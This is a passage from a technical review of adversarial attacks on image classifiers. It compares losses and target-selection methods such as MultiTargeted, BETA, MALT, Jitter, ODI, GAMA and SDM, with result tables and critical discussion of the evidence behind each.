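The gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point, but the setup favoured PGD. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's optimiser, step size and loss, and used one fixed set of choices for MultiTargeted. Extra restarts did little for PGD, and on CIFAR-10 MultiTargeted with one restart per class was stronger than PGD with hundreds. In a further comparison, MultiTargeted clearly beat PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks even when it attacked only the two wrong classes with the highest logits.

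Gowal and colleagues also tested three ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, and MultiTargeted was stronger on all three with as few as two target classes. Two of the networks, a standard one and one with extra layers meant to remove noise, differed in robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but were about the same under MultiTargeted. Earlier tests with randomly chosen targets had favoured the network with the extra layers. They suggest that this network has fewer wrong classes within reach, which is the condition under which PGD did worst in the linear experiment.

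On MNIST, ordinary PGD was slightly better. Gowal and colleagues explain this by noting that the network's logits are far from linear within the large MNIST perturbation budget. Each logit difference therefore has many peaks, and the attacker needs many restarts to find a good one. With nine wrong classes, MultiTargeted can give each class only a ninth of the restarts.

To test this, they compared the gradients at random points around each image. The more these gradients point in the same few directions, the closer the network is to linear. A small MNIST network was more linear than two larger ones, and it was the only one of the three on which MultiTargeted won at equal cost:

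| MNIST network | PGD | MultiTargeted, same cost | MultiTargeted, nine times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, large | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted roughly matched PGD on the larger networks. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three networks, and the small one also has much lower robust accuracy than the others.

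### Proposition 1 and the BETA attack

Robey and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear classifiers. Their Proposition 1, described earlier, states that maximising z_j − z_y over all wrong classes j and all permitted perturbations gives an adversarial example whenever one exists. The order of the two maximums doesn't matter, so the attacker can solve the same problem by maximising the difference separately for each wrong class and keeping the best result.

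The attack that follows from this is BETA, short for "best targeted attack".

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. For each class j, compute the gradient of z_j − z_y at that class's own perturbation.
3. Update each perturbation with a standard optimiser and project it back onto the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Keep the perturbation with the largest logit difference.

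Apart from the optimiser, this is close to MultiTargeted with one restart per class. Robey and colleagues describe their proposition as more general because the earlier theorem covers only linear functions. But the theorem shows that gradient ascent will find the maximum on a linear classifier, while the proposition assumes that the attacker can find the maximum for every class and shows what it would mean for any classifier. On a neural network, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find that maximum.

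The proposition also gives no reason to attack the classes separately, because an attacker who could maximise the ordinary margin exactly would reach the same largest value in a single search. Separate runs can help only because real searches are imperfect, and a run that targets one class throughout may avoid some of the local maxima where a run on the margin gets stuck.

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks. BETA took 30 steps per class, and AutoAttack took 100 steps in each of its gradient attacks. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack on all nine networks, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. On the most robust network, it was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA therefore did not maximise every difference exactly, because AutoAttack could not then have found any further adversarial examples. But BETA missed few images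 and was on average 5.11 times as fast.

Attacking each wrong class in turn seems to matter more here than the exact loss or optimiser. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, tied with BETA on one of the nine networks and was up to 0.13 points stronger on the others.

BETA can also generate the perturbations for adversarial training. Networks trained with PGD often lose robustness late in training, but Robey and colleagues report much less of this with BETA. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.91% to 39.45% for a PGD-trained network, but only from 45.22% to 45.00% for a BETA-trained one. However, training with BETA takes considerably more computation, and the two networks were about equally robust at their best checkpoints.

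### The cost of attacking every class

Attacking every wrong class separately takes 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, an ImageNet image needs 99,900 gradient computations, so attackers usually try only a few classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet.

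AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps on each of the nine, using a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio, DLR:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The targeted DLR denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because the ordinary DLR denominator fails when the target has the third-highest. On the cat picture with truck as the target, the loss would be −(z_cat − z_truck) / (z_cat − z_truck), which is always −1, so its gradient would be zero. If the classifier also has a class "ship" with a logit of −1, targeted DLR is −2/2.5, or −0.8, and it changes when the truck logit rises.

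Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, argue against rescaling the difference at all. They compared seven ways of scaling the logits on a CIFAR-10 network, and the plain difference z_t − z_y gave the most successful attacks, ahead of targeted DLR. The table gives their attack success rates, with 20 PGD steps per run, for the plain difference maximised for each wrong class and for the two usual losses.

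| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 78.78% |
| Margin | 49.13% | 74.55% | 81.19% |
| Each wrong class in turn | 51.36% | 76.52% | 82.97% |

The result in the last row is probably due in part to extra computation, since attacking every class takes many runs of 20 steps. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the approach than Gowal and colleagues' tests, which compared attacks using the same amount of computation.

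To reduce that computing time, Gao and colleagues attack only the few wrong classes with the highest logits, one after another, and stop at the first success. The computing time no longer grows with the number of classes. This took 76% less time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% less on CIFAR-100 than attacking every class. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a version of the attack came close to AutoAttack's success rate in 3% of the time.

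### Ranking targets by distance

The wrong class with the highest logit may not be the easiest to reach. In the earlier example, dog had the highest logit of the wrong classes, but only truck could overtake cat, so a good ranking would put truck first.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, propose such a ranking. They divide each class's logit gap by a measure of how fast the attack can close it:

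score_j = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖

For a linear classifier and the L2 norm, this score is exactly the distance from the image to the nearest point where the logits of class j and the true class are equal. The class with the lowest score therefore needs the smallest perturbation. Melamed and colleagues use an L-infinity budget in their experiments, for which the corresponding distance is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, so ranking classes with the L2 norm is only approximate, even for a linear classifier.

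The attack, MALT, works as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Compute the gradient of each of these logits at the original image.
3. Calculate the scores and rank the classes from nearest to farthest.
4. Run Auto-PGD with targeted DLR on the nine nearest classes in order, stopping at the first success.

The ranking uses gradients from the original image, so it is only useful if they don't change much within the budget. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks whose training images lie in a low-dimensional subspace. On two robust networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, they found that the gradients changed very little in random directions but more in the direction of an attack. The logits looked less linear on one image that AutoAttack had failed on than on the others. The ranking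 may therefore be least accurate on the difficult images, where a better target would help most.

MALT was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all nine networks tested, but the gains were tiny. On four CIFAR-100 networks, it lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or at most seven images in 10,000. On five ImageNet networks, the difference was 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three images in 5,000. Still, choosing target classes by confidence can miss some that work. For two ImageNet images, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack never targets.

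The larger benefit is speed. MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues count the forward and backward passes through the network for an image that withstands every attack:

| Part of the attack | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the classes | – | 100 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 200 | – |
| Auto-PGD on nine targets | 1,800 | 1,800 |
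| FAB, a search for the smallest perturbation, on nine targets | 2,727 | – |
| Square, a black-box random search | 5,000 | – |
| Total | 9,727 | 1,900 |

MALT saves computation only by leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks, since its ranking adds 100 passes. The ranking finds enough extra adversarial examples that, on these networks, the attacker loses nothing by leaving those attacks out. AutoAttack includes Square and FAB partly to guard against defences that mislead gradient attacks, and these tests don't show that MALT could replace them against such defences.

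### One run instead of nine

Even nine runs per image take a lot of compute. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity asked in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* whether a single untargeted run could do as well. They start Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switch to DLR. Their simplest version, Variant A, uses the cross-entropy gradient only in the initial phase, before the main loop. This can still matter a great deal, because Auto-PGD's first step is twice the perturbation budget and moves almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range.

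Variant A+ begins the DLR phase with a few extra steps that maximise the negative of targeted DLR, using the class with the tenth-highest logit as the target. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from that class. Differentiating the loss shows that, while the classifier is correct, these steps also lower the true logit and raise the third- and fourth-highest logits. The runner-up's logit does not appear in the loss. The attack switches to ordinary DLR once the identity of the tenth class stabilises across the batch of images.

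The table shows the robust accuracy of four networks of the same design under attacks with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps per run. SVHN is a dataset of house number photos.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
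| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On all 12 networks, Variant A+ fell short of the targeted attack by 0.01 to 0.70 percentage points. The targeted attack took five to eight times as long as Variant A+ on the eight networks where each attack had one restart, but only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long on the other four, where the untargeted attacks had five restarts.

The order of the losses matters: starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was weaker than using DLR throughout. Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy follows the same successful pattern, starting with a mixture of wrong classes and gradually concentrating on the runner-up. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results suggest that much of the benefit of trying several classes comes from choosing a better direction early.

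### Fixing the target during the attack

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) applies a similar idea to black-box attacks. Some of these attacks try random changes and keep those that lower the true class's probability. This objective doesn't favour any wrong class, so the attack can use many queries moving towards one class and then another. The paper's method runs the untargeted attack briefly, picks the wrong class with the highest probability at that point, and targets it for the rest of the run.

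They first waited to switch until the same class had led for several successful steps in a row. Switching after a fixed number of steps worked equally well, whether that number was 5 or 500. They therefore recommend a fixed early switch.

On ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet classifier, the switch raised the success rate of an attack called SimBA from 43% to 70%, and that of the Square attack with cross-entropy from 81% to 94%. Both results were close to those of an attacker who knew in advance which class the untargeted attack would end up in. That class need not be the easiest to reach, so the comparison does not show that the leading class is the best target. Choosing a reasonable target is still essential, because with a random wrong class the success rates fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square.

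The benefit depended on the loss. In a longer test on ResNet-50, fixing a target improved the Square attack with cross-entropy from 85.0% to 98.0%. With the margin loss, the attack reached 98.7% with or without a fixed target. Tariolle and Yger conclude that fixing a target is a substitute for the margin loss, which already follows the leading wrong class at every step. Fixing a target also did not help Bandits, a black-box attack that estimates gradients.

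They found no significant benefit on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks either. On the larger one, most of the 50 test images either changed class within 100 steps or withstood the whole attack, so a better choice of target might have saved time on only nine or ten.

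## Losses that shape the whole output vector

An attacker can use a loss that depends on every output, rather than one that compares the true class with a single other class. These attacks usually also add noise, vary their starting points or change the loss partway through, so when they succeed more often, the extra logits may not be the reason.

### Attacks that reach few classes

In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes networks assign to attacked images. They ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Most mistakes were between particular pairs of classes. On average, each network classified 243 cat images as dogs and 243 dog images as cats, but only 8 cat images as cars.

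They argue that attacks reach too few classes and therefore miss adversarial examples. The counts alone don't show this, since dog may be the easiest class to reach from cat. A better test is whether an attack that tries more classes succeeds more often.

### Jitter

Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to do this. Until the image is misclassified, the attacker maximises

‖q + n − Y‖, where q = softmax(10 · z / max|z_j|)

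Y is the target vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and n is Gaussian noise that the attacker redraws at each step. The loss has three parts.

The first is a rescaling, in which the attacker divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them and multiplies by 10, so that very large or small logits no longer distort the softmax. This turns the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 10, 5 and 0. Unlike DLR, the rescaling is still affected by adding the same constant to every logit. Adding 8 to each of the original logits would give 10, 9 and 8, which the rescaling would leave unchanged.

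The second part replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the outputs and Y. Unlike cross-entropy, this distance depends on how the classifier spreads the wrong-class probability. If cat has a probability of 0.40, the distance is 0.83 when dog has 0.58 and truck 0.02, but only 0.73 when both have 0.30. Leaving out the noise, the gradient's multiplier for wrong class k is proportional to

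q_k (q_k + q_y − Σ_j q_j²)

A class's weight therefore grows faster than its probability. With the cat picture's original probabilities, dog gets 82% of the class weight, compared with 73% under cross-entropy.

The third part, the noise, changes these weights at random. If the noise adds a large positive number to truck's output, the next step favours truck. Schwinn and colleagues found that the noise did not help with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy uses only the true class's output, so noise added after the softmax normally changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

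With 100 steps of Auto-PGD for each loss, Jitter gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks tested. Its largest gain over the next-best loss was 13.8 percentage points, on a network by Jin and Rinard. On the other 18, the gain was between 0.03 and 2.29 points, and the median over all 19 was about half a point.

Schwinn and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Jin and Rinard's network:

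| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaling | 18.29% |
| Distance with rescaling | 18.13% |
| Distance with rescaling and noise | 7.54% |

Most of the drop comes from the rescaling, and most of the rest comes from the noise. Using all the outputs in the loss accounts for only 0.16 points by itself, but the noise would have no effect without it. The network's logits are unusually close to zero, so even its most confident prediction has a probability below 51%. Rescaling probably accounts for a much smaller share of the drop on ordinary networks.

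The noise also mattered on a network by Ding and colleagues, where using the distance without noise was more than 3 points weaker than Jitter. On that network, DLR never changed an image's label to car or truck, while Jitter changed labels to noticeably more classes. This is better evidence for the value of diversity than the original counts.

Extra computation doesn't explain Jitter's gains. DLR with five restarts of 200 steps was weaker than a single 100-step run of Jitter on every network. Schwinn and colleagues did tune the amount of noise for each network, though only on 100 images.

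Once the attack succeeds, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the perturbation and keeps only misclassified points. This reduced the average L2 norm of the perturbations to 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy, without affecting the success rate.

### Starting in a random logit direction

Jitter adds randomness at every step, while output diversified initialisation (ODI), introduced in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), adds it only at the start of each run. Ordinary restarts use random pixel noise, which barely changes the logits, and ODI addresses this weakness.

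A signed step of 0.031 raises the linear score from the first section by about 0.95. If each of the 3,072 inputs instead moves up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the changes cancel. With an average weight of 0.01, the typical change in the score is about 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017.

ODI looks for starting points with different logits.

1. Pick a random point within the budget.
2. Draw a random number w_j between −1 and 1 for each class, including the true one.
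3. Take two signed steps, each as large as the whole budget, to raise Σ_j w_j z_j.
4. Run PGD with an ordinary loss from there. Tashiro and colleagues use the margin.
5. Draw new numbers for each restart.

During the two ODI steps, the gradient is Σ_j w_j ∇z_j, so each logit's multiplier is its random number w_j. These multipliers need not sum to zero and do not depend on the true label. In about half of the restarts, w_y is positive and the attack starts by pushing the true logit up.

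On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logit vectors of two starting points was 0.38 with uniform pixel noise and 6.41 with ODI. Two steps of ordinary PGD gave only 0.43, so following the usual loss does not spread the starting points in logit space either.

Tashiro and colleagues compared 20 restarts of PGD with and without ODI, counting the two ODI steps in the total. ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attack with ODI used 400 steps per image and was slightly stronger than the tuned PGD attack of Gowal and colleagues with 180,000. With 3,000 steps, it lowered robust accuracy to 44.00%, about the same as MultiTargeted with 180,000.

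The difference was larger on some other defences. Tashiro and colleagues tested six more CIFAR-10 networks, and ODI lowered robust accuracy by 0.84 to 4.50 points on five of them. On the sixth, accuracy fell from 56.49% to 39.52%, which moved the network from third place to last.

The gain seems to come from making the restarts differ. With a single restart, ODI was sometimes weaker than an ordinary random start, because a random logit direction is often poor. With several restarts, at least one direction tends to be useful. The large initial steps do not explain the gain, since 16 ODI steps of one-eighth the size worked equally well.

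The same idea helps black-box attackers who have access to other networks. They compute pixel changes that push those networks' logits in random directions, then try the changes on the target. This cut the average number of queries that the SimBA attack needed on ImageNet by a factor of two to three. It depended on good substitute networks, because pixel changes computed on networks with random parameters did not produce varied outputs on the target.

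### Moving away from the clean output

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use the clean image's outputs to guide the attack. Their guided adversarial margin attack, or GAMA, maximises

p_r − p_y + λ Σ_j (p_j − p_j⁰)²

The first two terms are the probability margin. The last term is the squared distance between the current probabilities and those of the clean image, p_j⁰. The coefficient λ starts high and falls steadily to zero.

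Writing d_j for the change p_j − p_j⁰, the derivative of the distance term with respect to logit z_k, before multiplying by λ, is

2 p_k (d_k − Σ_j p_j d_j)

The distance term therefore raises the logits of classes that have gained more probability than average and lowers the others. The average weights each class by its current probability.

Suppose the attack has changed the cat picture's probabilities from 0.665 to 0.50 for cat, from 0.245 to 0.26 for dog and from 0.090 to 0.24 for truck. Dog is still the runner-up, so the probability margin gives it 85% of the class weight, but the distance term gives truck 76% because truck's probability has risen far more. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum, since the attack continues in directions that have already worked. The effect would help in the earlier example where only truck could overtake cat, but it could equally reinforce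 an early mistake.

They also describe the term as smoothing the loss, and illustrate this with a function of one number:

1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)²

This function has a low peak at x = −1 and a much higher one at about 1.37. Gradient ascent from x = −2 stops at the low peak. Adding (x + 2)², the squared distance from the start, removes the low peak, so the search continues to about 1.7. As the weight of the added term falls to zero, the remaining peak moves back to 1.37 and the search follows it. The example works because the higher peak is farther from the start, which may not be true when attacking an image.

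The term has to vanish because a large distance does not mean misclassification. If the classifier became completely certain of "cat", the squared distance would be 0.18. An output of 0.45 for cat, 0.46 for dog and 0.09 for truck is misclassified but has a squared distance of only 0.09. With λ fixed at 50, the first output would score better on the attack's objective.

The distance term has no gradient when the current outputs equal the reference outputs. GAMA starts by randomly moving every pixel up or down by the full budget. The printed algorithm uses this noisy image as the reference, although the formula uses the clean one. Under the printed algorithm, the first step therefore depends only on the margin term, and the distance term only reinforces the change in outputs during later steps.

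Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA with 100 steps on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks. A single run lowered robust accuracy by 0.31 to 1.04 percentage points more than the strongest of PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD and FAB. It also came within 0.4 points of a margin attack that ran separately on five target classes and used five times as many steps, and it was slightly stronger than that attack on two networks. A single GAMA run therefore gets much of the benefit of attacking several target classes separately.

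In their ablations on a TRADES network, the probability margin was stronger than the logit margin, and the decaying distance term and the starting noise each improved the 100-step attack. The ablations don't show whether the distance term helps by using all the outputs or just by changing the loss during the run.

### Changing the loss without a new term

In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divide a PGD run into equal stages and use a different ordinary loss in each, starting each stage where the last one stopped. On all 25 defended networks they tested, switching from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss beat using either loss in the pair throughout.

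They also tried other ways of combining the losses. The table gives robust accuracy for two CIFAR-10 networks attacked with 100 steps in total and no random start.

| Loss | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.24% | 55.47% |
| Margin | 52.59% | 54.21% |
| Weighted sum of the two, better of two mixtures | 51.59% | 54.18% |
| One separate 50-step run with each | 50.75% | 53.68% |
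| Margin, then cross-entropy | 50.95% | 53.76% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 50.29% | 53.45% |
| Margin, then DLR | 52.63% | 54.23% |

Switching from the margin loss to DLR brought no improvement, so changing the loss is not enough by itself. The useful combinations include cross-entropy, which gives weight to every wrong class, and they work best when cross-entropy comes first. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found the same order best for Auto-PGD.

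About three-quarters of the staged attack's gain comes from trying two different losses on each image, and the rest comes from starting the second stage from the first stage's result. Averaged over 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the staged attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points compared with the better single loss, while two separate 50-step runs, one with each loss, lowered it by 0.77.

Antoniou and colleagues then compared GAMA with a three-stage version whose stages use cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, using GAMA's step sizes for both attacks. The staged attack was stronger on 11 of 15 networks, equal on two and weaker on two. The difference was at most 0.20 points on all but one network, where it was 1.10. GAMA's distance term is therefore not necessary for results this good. The term may work mainly because it makes the early loss different from the late one, though Antoniou and colleagues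 say this needs more experiments.

They draw a similar conclusion about margin decomposition, an attack by Ma and colleagues that first follows one of the margin's two terms. With the same step-size schedule, the staged attack was stronger on 13 of the 15 networks. That comparison doesn't include the four defences on which margin decomposition made the largest difference, so separating the terms may still matter for those defences.

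A toy example in the same paper is less convincing. It is meant to show cross-entropy finding a misclassified point while the margin loss gets stuck. With the printed numbers, the nearest misclassified point is about 0.50 away, which is outside the budget of 0.4, so neither loss could find one.

### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues carry staging further. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization or SDM, first lowers the true class's probability and then tries to gather the remaining probability on one rival. It has five stages. The loss in the first stage is

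−p_y

In stage n, from the second to the fifth, the loss for an image that is still correctly classified is

(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n))

where p_(n) is the nth-highest probability, counting the true class. The denominator also contains a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Once the image is misclassified, a different denominator takes over, so that raising the loss still means raising p_r and lowering p_(n).

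Lowering p_y is the same as raising −log p_y, so the gradient in SDM's first stage differs from the cross-entropy gradient only in length. Liu and colleagues criticise this objective with their example of two attacks on one image. In the second stage, as long as the classifier is correct, the second-highest probability is p_r itself, so the denominator is the tiny constant and the attack follows the probability margin. SDM therefore begins with nearly the same sequence that Antoniou and colleagues found effective.

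The third stage is new. For the cat picture, its derivatives are in the proportions 1 for dog, −0.73 for cat and −0.27 for truck, so part of the step lowers the truck logit. The fourth and fifth stages do the same for the classes ranked fourth and fifth.

Liu and colleagues reason that this raises the highest wrong-class probability, but lowering only the truck logit raises the cat and dog probabilities in the same proportion. If truck's probability fell to zero, cat would rise from 0.665 to 0.731 and dog from 0.245 to 0.269, widening the gap between them. Any benefit of these stages must come from how the pixel changes affect the cat and dog logits, or from moving the search to a new area.

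The five stages form a cycle, and each cycle starts where the last one ended. A 1,000-step attack has five cycles with 40 steps per stage, a 100-step attack has two cycles with ten steps per stage, and a 10-step attack has one cycle with two steps per stage.

Liu and colleagues tested SDM against five defences: standard adversarial training, TRADES and three later variants of adversarial training called MART, HAT and LOAT. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 for all but standard adversarial training, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The error rates include images that the network misclassified without an attack. All the attacks except AutoAttack used 1,000 steps in total.

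| Attack | TRADES | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.15% | 45.91% | 46.47% | 45.31% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 52.62% | 48.16% | 46.96% | 47.67% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 49.61% | 46.81% | 47.04% | 46.13% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 52.86% | 50.36% | 47.08% | 47.71% |
| SDM | 53.30% | 52.35% | 47.94% | 48.72% |
| AutoAttack | 53.02% | 52.16% | 47.23% | 48.41% |

SDM had the highest error rate in every column, but it led AutoAttack by only 0.19 to 0.71 points. It beat Auto-PGD with DLR by an average of 1.57 points and PGD by an average of 3.49 across all five defences, two datasets and two kinds of budget.

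PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack used their steps in one long run, Auto-PGD used five restarts of 200 steps, and SDM used one run that returned to its first loss four times. AutoAttack kept its default settings, which require more computation than SDM, so extra steps do not explain SDM's better results.

Some of the baselines may have been weak. The Carlini and Wagner attack was stronger than PGD under the L-infinity budget but weaker with an L2 budget of 1.0. In the L2 tests, its error rate on the TRADES network was 52.31%, compared with 59.63% for PGD, and on MART it fell more than 10 points behind PGD. These low results inflate SDM's average lead of 3.77 points over the Carlini and Wagner attack.

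SDM's lead over AutoAttack is the more surprising result, since margin decomposition never outperformed AutoAttack. An independent test of SDM on the public RobustBench networks would make the result easier to trust.

Liu and colleagues don't report a run that leaves out a stage or uses a single cycle for all 1,000 steps, so their results can't show whether suppressing the third, fourth and fifth classes helps. Cross-entropy followed by the probability margin, repeated five times, might work just as well.

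### Leaving a whole group of classes

The attacks so far use the extra logits to reach a goal that involves only the true class and one rival, but the goal can also involve more classes. Mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese cat is usually harmless, so *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) counts an attack as successful only if the model predicts a class outside the true class's superclass, a group of similar classes.

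The attacker now has to push down every class in the group, because any of them could take the lead. Kumano and colleagues compare several ways to do this. The simplest losses take the highest logit outside the group and subtract one of three quantities:

- the highest logit in the group
- the log-sum-exp of the group's logits
- the sum of the group's logits

In the cat picture, suppose cat and dog form a group and truck is outside it. All three losses raise the truck logit. The first lowers only the cat logit. The second splits the decrease between the cat and dog logits in proportion to their probabilities, 73% to 27%. The third lowers both equally.

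The table gives the share of images that adversarially trained networks still placed in the right superclass after 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has five classes per superclass, and the ImageNet grouping averages 1.79.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Cross-entropy on the true class | 43.1% | 26.1% |
| Outside logit minus highest in group | 28.2% | 24.5% |
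| Outside logit minus log-sum-exp of group | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Outside logit minus sum of group | 35.4% | 29.0% |
| Sum of cross-entropies over group | 72.1% | 37.2% |
| Minus log of the group's total probability | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Outside class minus sum of group, each logit times its probability | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Giving every class in the group equal weight made the attack worse than following only the highest-scoring class, while weighting the classes by probability made it slightly better on CIFAR-100. The last loss in the table gives a clearer comparison. When Kumano and colleagues replaced its sum over the group with the leading class alone, accuracy under attack rose from 26.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 21.7% to 21.9% on ImageNet. Both versions use the same number of steps and the same kind of random start, so the extra classes explain the difference. These classes matter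 more when the groups are larger.

Kumano and colleagues suggest that following only the leading class causes oscillation, because another class in the group rises as the first one falls. Lin and colleagues saw similar switching in targeted attacks.

The sum of cross-entropies fails for a different reason. In a group of m classes, its derivative with respect to the logit of class k in the group is m·p_k − 1, which is positive when the class's probability p_k is above 1/m. In the cat picture, the derivatives are 0.33 for cat, −0.51 for dog and 0.18 for truck, so the attack makes "cat" more likely. The attack can increase the loss without limit by pushing the probabilities of the other classes in the group towards zero, without changing the prediction.

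Kumano and colleagues' general advice against cross-entropy in these losses is broader than their results support. The negative log of the group's total probability is also a cross-entropy, with the whole group in place of the true class, and it was stronger than the three simple logit losses on both defended networks. It increases with the log-sum-exp of all the logits outside the group minus the log-sum-exp of those inside it.

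Separate targeted attacks on every class outside the group were stronger still, but much slower. On CIFAR-100, they lowered superclass accuracy to 25.4% in 138 minutes, while the best single run reached 26.3% in about one minute.

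## Effects on classifiers without a defence

Against a classifier with no defence, an ordinary white-box attack succeeds on nearly every image. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than two dozen multi-step gradient attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. Each attack succeeded on at least 95.5% of the images. The simplest, which takes ten signed gradient steps on cross-entropy, reached 99.6%. Only the single-step FGSM fell well below this range, at 49.2%.

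Attacks on undefended classifiers usually have success rates too close to 100% to distinguish between losses. The differences appear in other measures, such as the number of steps or whether the perturbation also fools a second network. One exception is Ma and colleagues' network with label smoothing, which partly withstood PGD.

### Steps and perturbation size

Ozbulak and colleagues compared the speed of different losses in targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. They created 1,000 adversarial examples with each loss and counted the steps until the model predicted the target class. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant. In the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes always added up to the same total.

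| Loss | Average steps, same multiplier | Average steps, same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, raw gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Cross-entropy, signed gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Margin between target and its strongest rival | 126 | 95 |

The first experiment mostly compares the lengths of the gradients, as Ozbulak and colleagues point out. With equal steps, the raw cross-entropy gradient was fastest and needed the smallest L2 perturbation. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations around half the means.

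The signed version falls from first place to last, at least partly because of how the steps were equalised. For a linear function, when the absolute changes must add up to a fixed total, a step along the raw gradient always gains at least as much as a signed step, because it changes the pixels with the largest gradients most. Under an L-infinity budget, the signed step is best, so this result is not an argument against signed steps in PGD.

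Ozbulak and colleagues explain why cross-entropy is faster than the logit losses by looking at the start of the attack. The classifier is then confident in the original class, so the cross-entropy gradient lowers that class's logit while raising the target's, whereas the single-logit loss only raises the target's. This doesn't explain why cross-entropy is also faster than the margin loss, whose gradient also compares the target with the original class at the start. Their version of the margin loss adjusts its two terms to aim for a lead of 20 for the target's logit, which may slow it down. The non-target class with the highest logit may also change during the attack, as Lin and colleagues found in other targeted attacks, and cross-entropy can lower the logits of several such classes at once.

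The L2 result may not contradict Carlini and Wagner, who needed perturbations about 25% larger with cross-entropy than with the logit margin, because the two experiments used different searches. Carlini and Wagner minimised the loss and the distance together, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues followed the loss alone and measured the perturbation when the prediction first changed. Cross-entropy may lead fairly directly to the target but still be hard to balance against a penalty on distance.

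Ozbulak and colleagues also trained networks to tell attacked images from clean ones. AlexNet, an early, fairly simple network, recognised only 30% of the images attacked with the raw cross-entropy gradient, but 94% of those attacked through the target's logit alone. The much deeper ResNet-152 recognised at least 94% of the images from each attack, so a small perturbation does little to hide an attack from a good detector.

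### The limit after success

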